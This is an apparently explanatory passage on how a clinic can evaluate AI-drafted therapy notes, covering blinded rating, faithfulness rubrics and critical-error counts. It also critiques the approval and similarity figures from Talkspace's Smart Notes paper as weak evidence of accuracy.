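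Before anyone sees the results, the clinic should decide what counts as good enough, including the minimum for risk statements. It then needs recordings of its own sessions, with consent from both client and therapist. A reasonable start would be 50 to 100 ordinary sessions from as many clients and therapists as possible. Sessions chosen because they contain a risk should form a separate set.

The natural comparison is with the notes therapists have already written for these sessions, because notes written for a study might be unusually careful or hurried. But existing notes may include details that aren't in the recording, such as the client's appearance or something from an earlier session. Raters need a way to mark these as impossible to check rather than invented.

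All the notes should have the same headings and appear in random order without the writers' names. Raters may still recognise a model's style, so the clinic should ask them to guess who wrote each note and report how often they were right. Two therapists should rate every note independently, using a rubric for coverage and checking faithfulness by looking for a passage that supports each sentence. A single 1-to-5 score for faithfulness isn't enough, since the less faithful notes scored higher on that scale in *TN-Eval*. A rubric item should count as covered only if the sentence that covers it is supported.

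Critical errors need their own counts, each with a suitable denominator:

| Critical error | Count it among |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a suicide or self-harm risk | Sessions in which the client disclosed one |
| Leaves out or reverses a denial of risk | Sessions in which the client denied one |
| Gives the wrong drug or dose | Sessions that mention medication |
| Presents the therapist's interpretation as the client's statement | Sessions in which the therapist offered one |
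| Invents a plan or diagnosis | All sessions |

The analysis can then use paired differences to compare coverage and faithfulness, correcting for sessions that share a client or therapist, and calculate upper bounds for the critical errors. If therapists are going to edit the drafts, raters should also check the edited versions, because a fluent draft might discourage careful reading and errors left in the final note are the ones that matter to the next therapist. The clinic should repeat at least part of the test whenever the provider changes the model.

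### Smart Notes and the meaning of 98% approval

Talkspace, an online therapy company, launched a tool called Smart Notes in 2024. If both therapist and client have agreed, it drafts a note from the transcript or messages of a session. The therapist must make at least one edit before submitting it. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (Padmanabhan et al., 2026) describes the tool's first year. All five authors work for Talkspace.

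In an average week after the full launch, 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of those on contract used the tool. After submitting a note, they could give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 97.7% from full-time therapists and 98.4% from those on contract were positive.

These figures are good evidence that therapists found the tool acceptable and were willing to use it. The raters also had an advantage over those in most studies, because they had taken part in the session. But a thumbs-up doesn't show that the therapist compared the note with what the client said. Therapists may have liked the note because it saved time, had the right format or was easy to correct.

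Approval also depends on how many errors therapists notice. Suppose 10% of one tool's drafts contain a false statement, and therapists notice a fifth of these and always respond with a thumbs-down. Approval is then 98%. A second tool with false statements in only 2% of its drafts would get the same rating if therapists noticed every one, although the first tool produces five times as many drafts with false statements. Omissions may be even harder to notice, because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

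Therapists rated only 6.5% of the notes, and they did so after editing, so some may have rated the corrected version. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the low response rate could have biased the results. They argue that therapists' continued use of the tool supports the high ratings, but therapists might keep using a tool that saves time even if it sometimes makes mistakes they don't notice.

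The company also compared each draft with the submitted note, and the two were 93% similar on average. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this to mean that the drafts needed few edits. It could equally mean that therapists made the compulsory edit and read no further. The similarity measure has the same form as ROUGE's F1, so it is also a poor guide to how important an edit was. If a therapist restored a missing "denies" to a 200-word note, the two versions would still share more than 99% of their words.

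Before the tool came into wider use, five clinicians at Talkspace assessed it with a rubric that covered diagnosis, high-risk clients, mental health assessment, presenting problems and treatment goals. The paper doesn't report the results or any comparison of notes with transcripts. Talkspace has the drafts, the submitted notes and the encrypted transcripts. With clients' consent, its clinicians could check a random sample of a few hundred notes against the transcripts, sentence by sentence, and count separately the errors that therapists corrected and those that stayed in the record.
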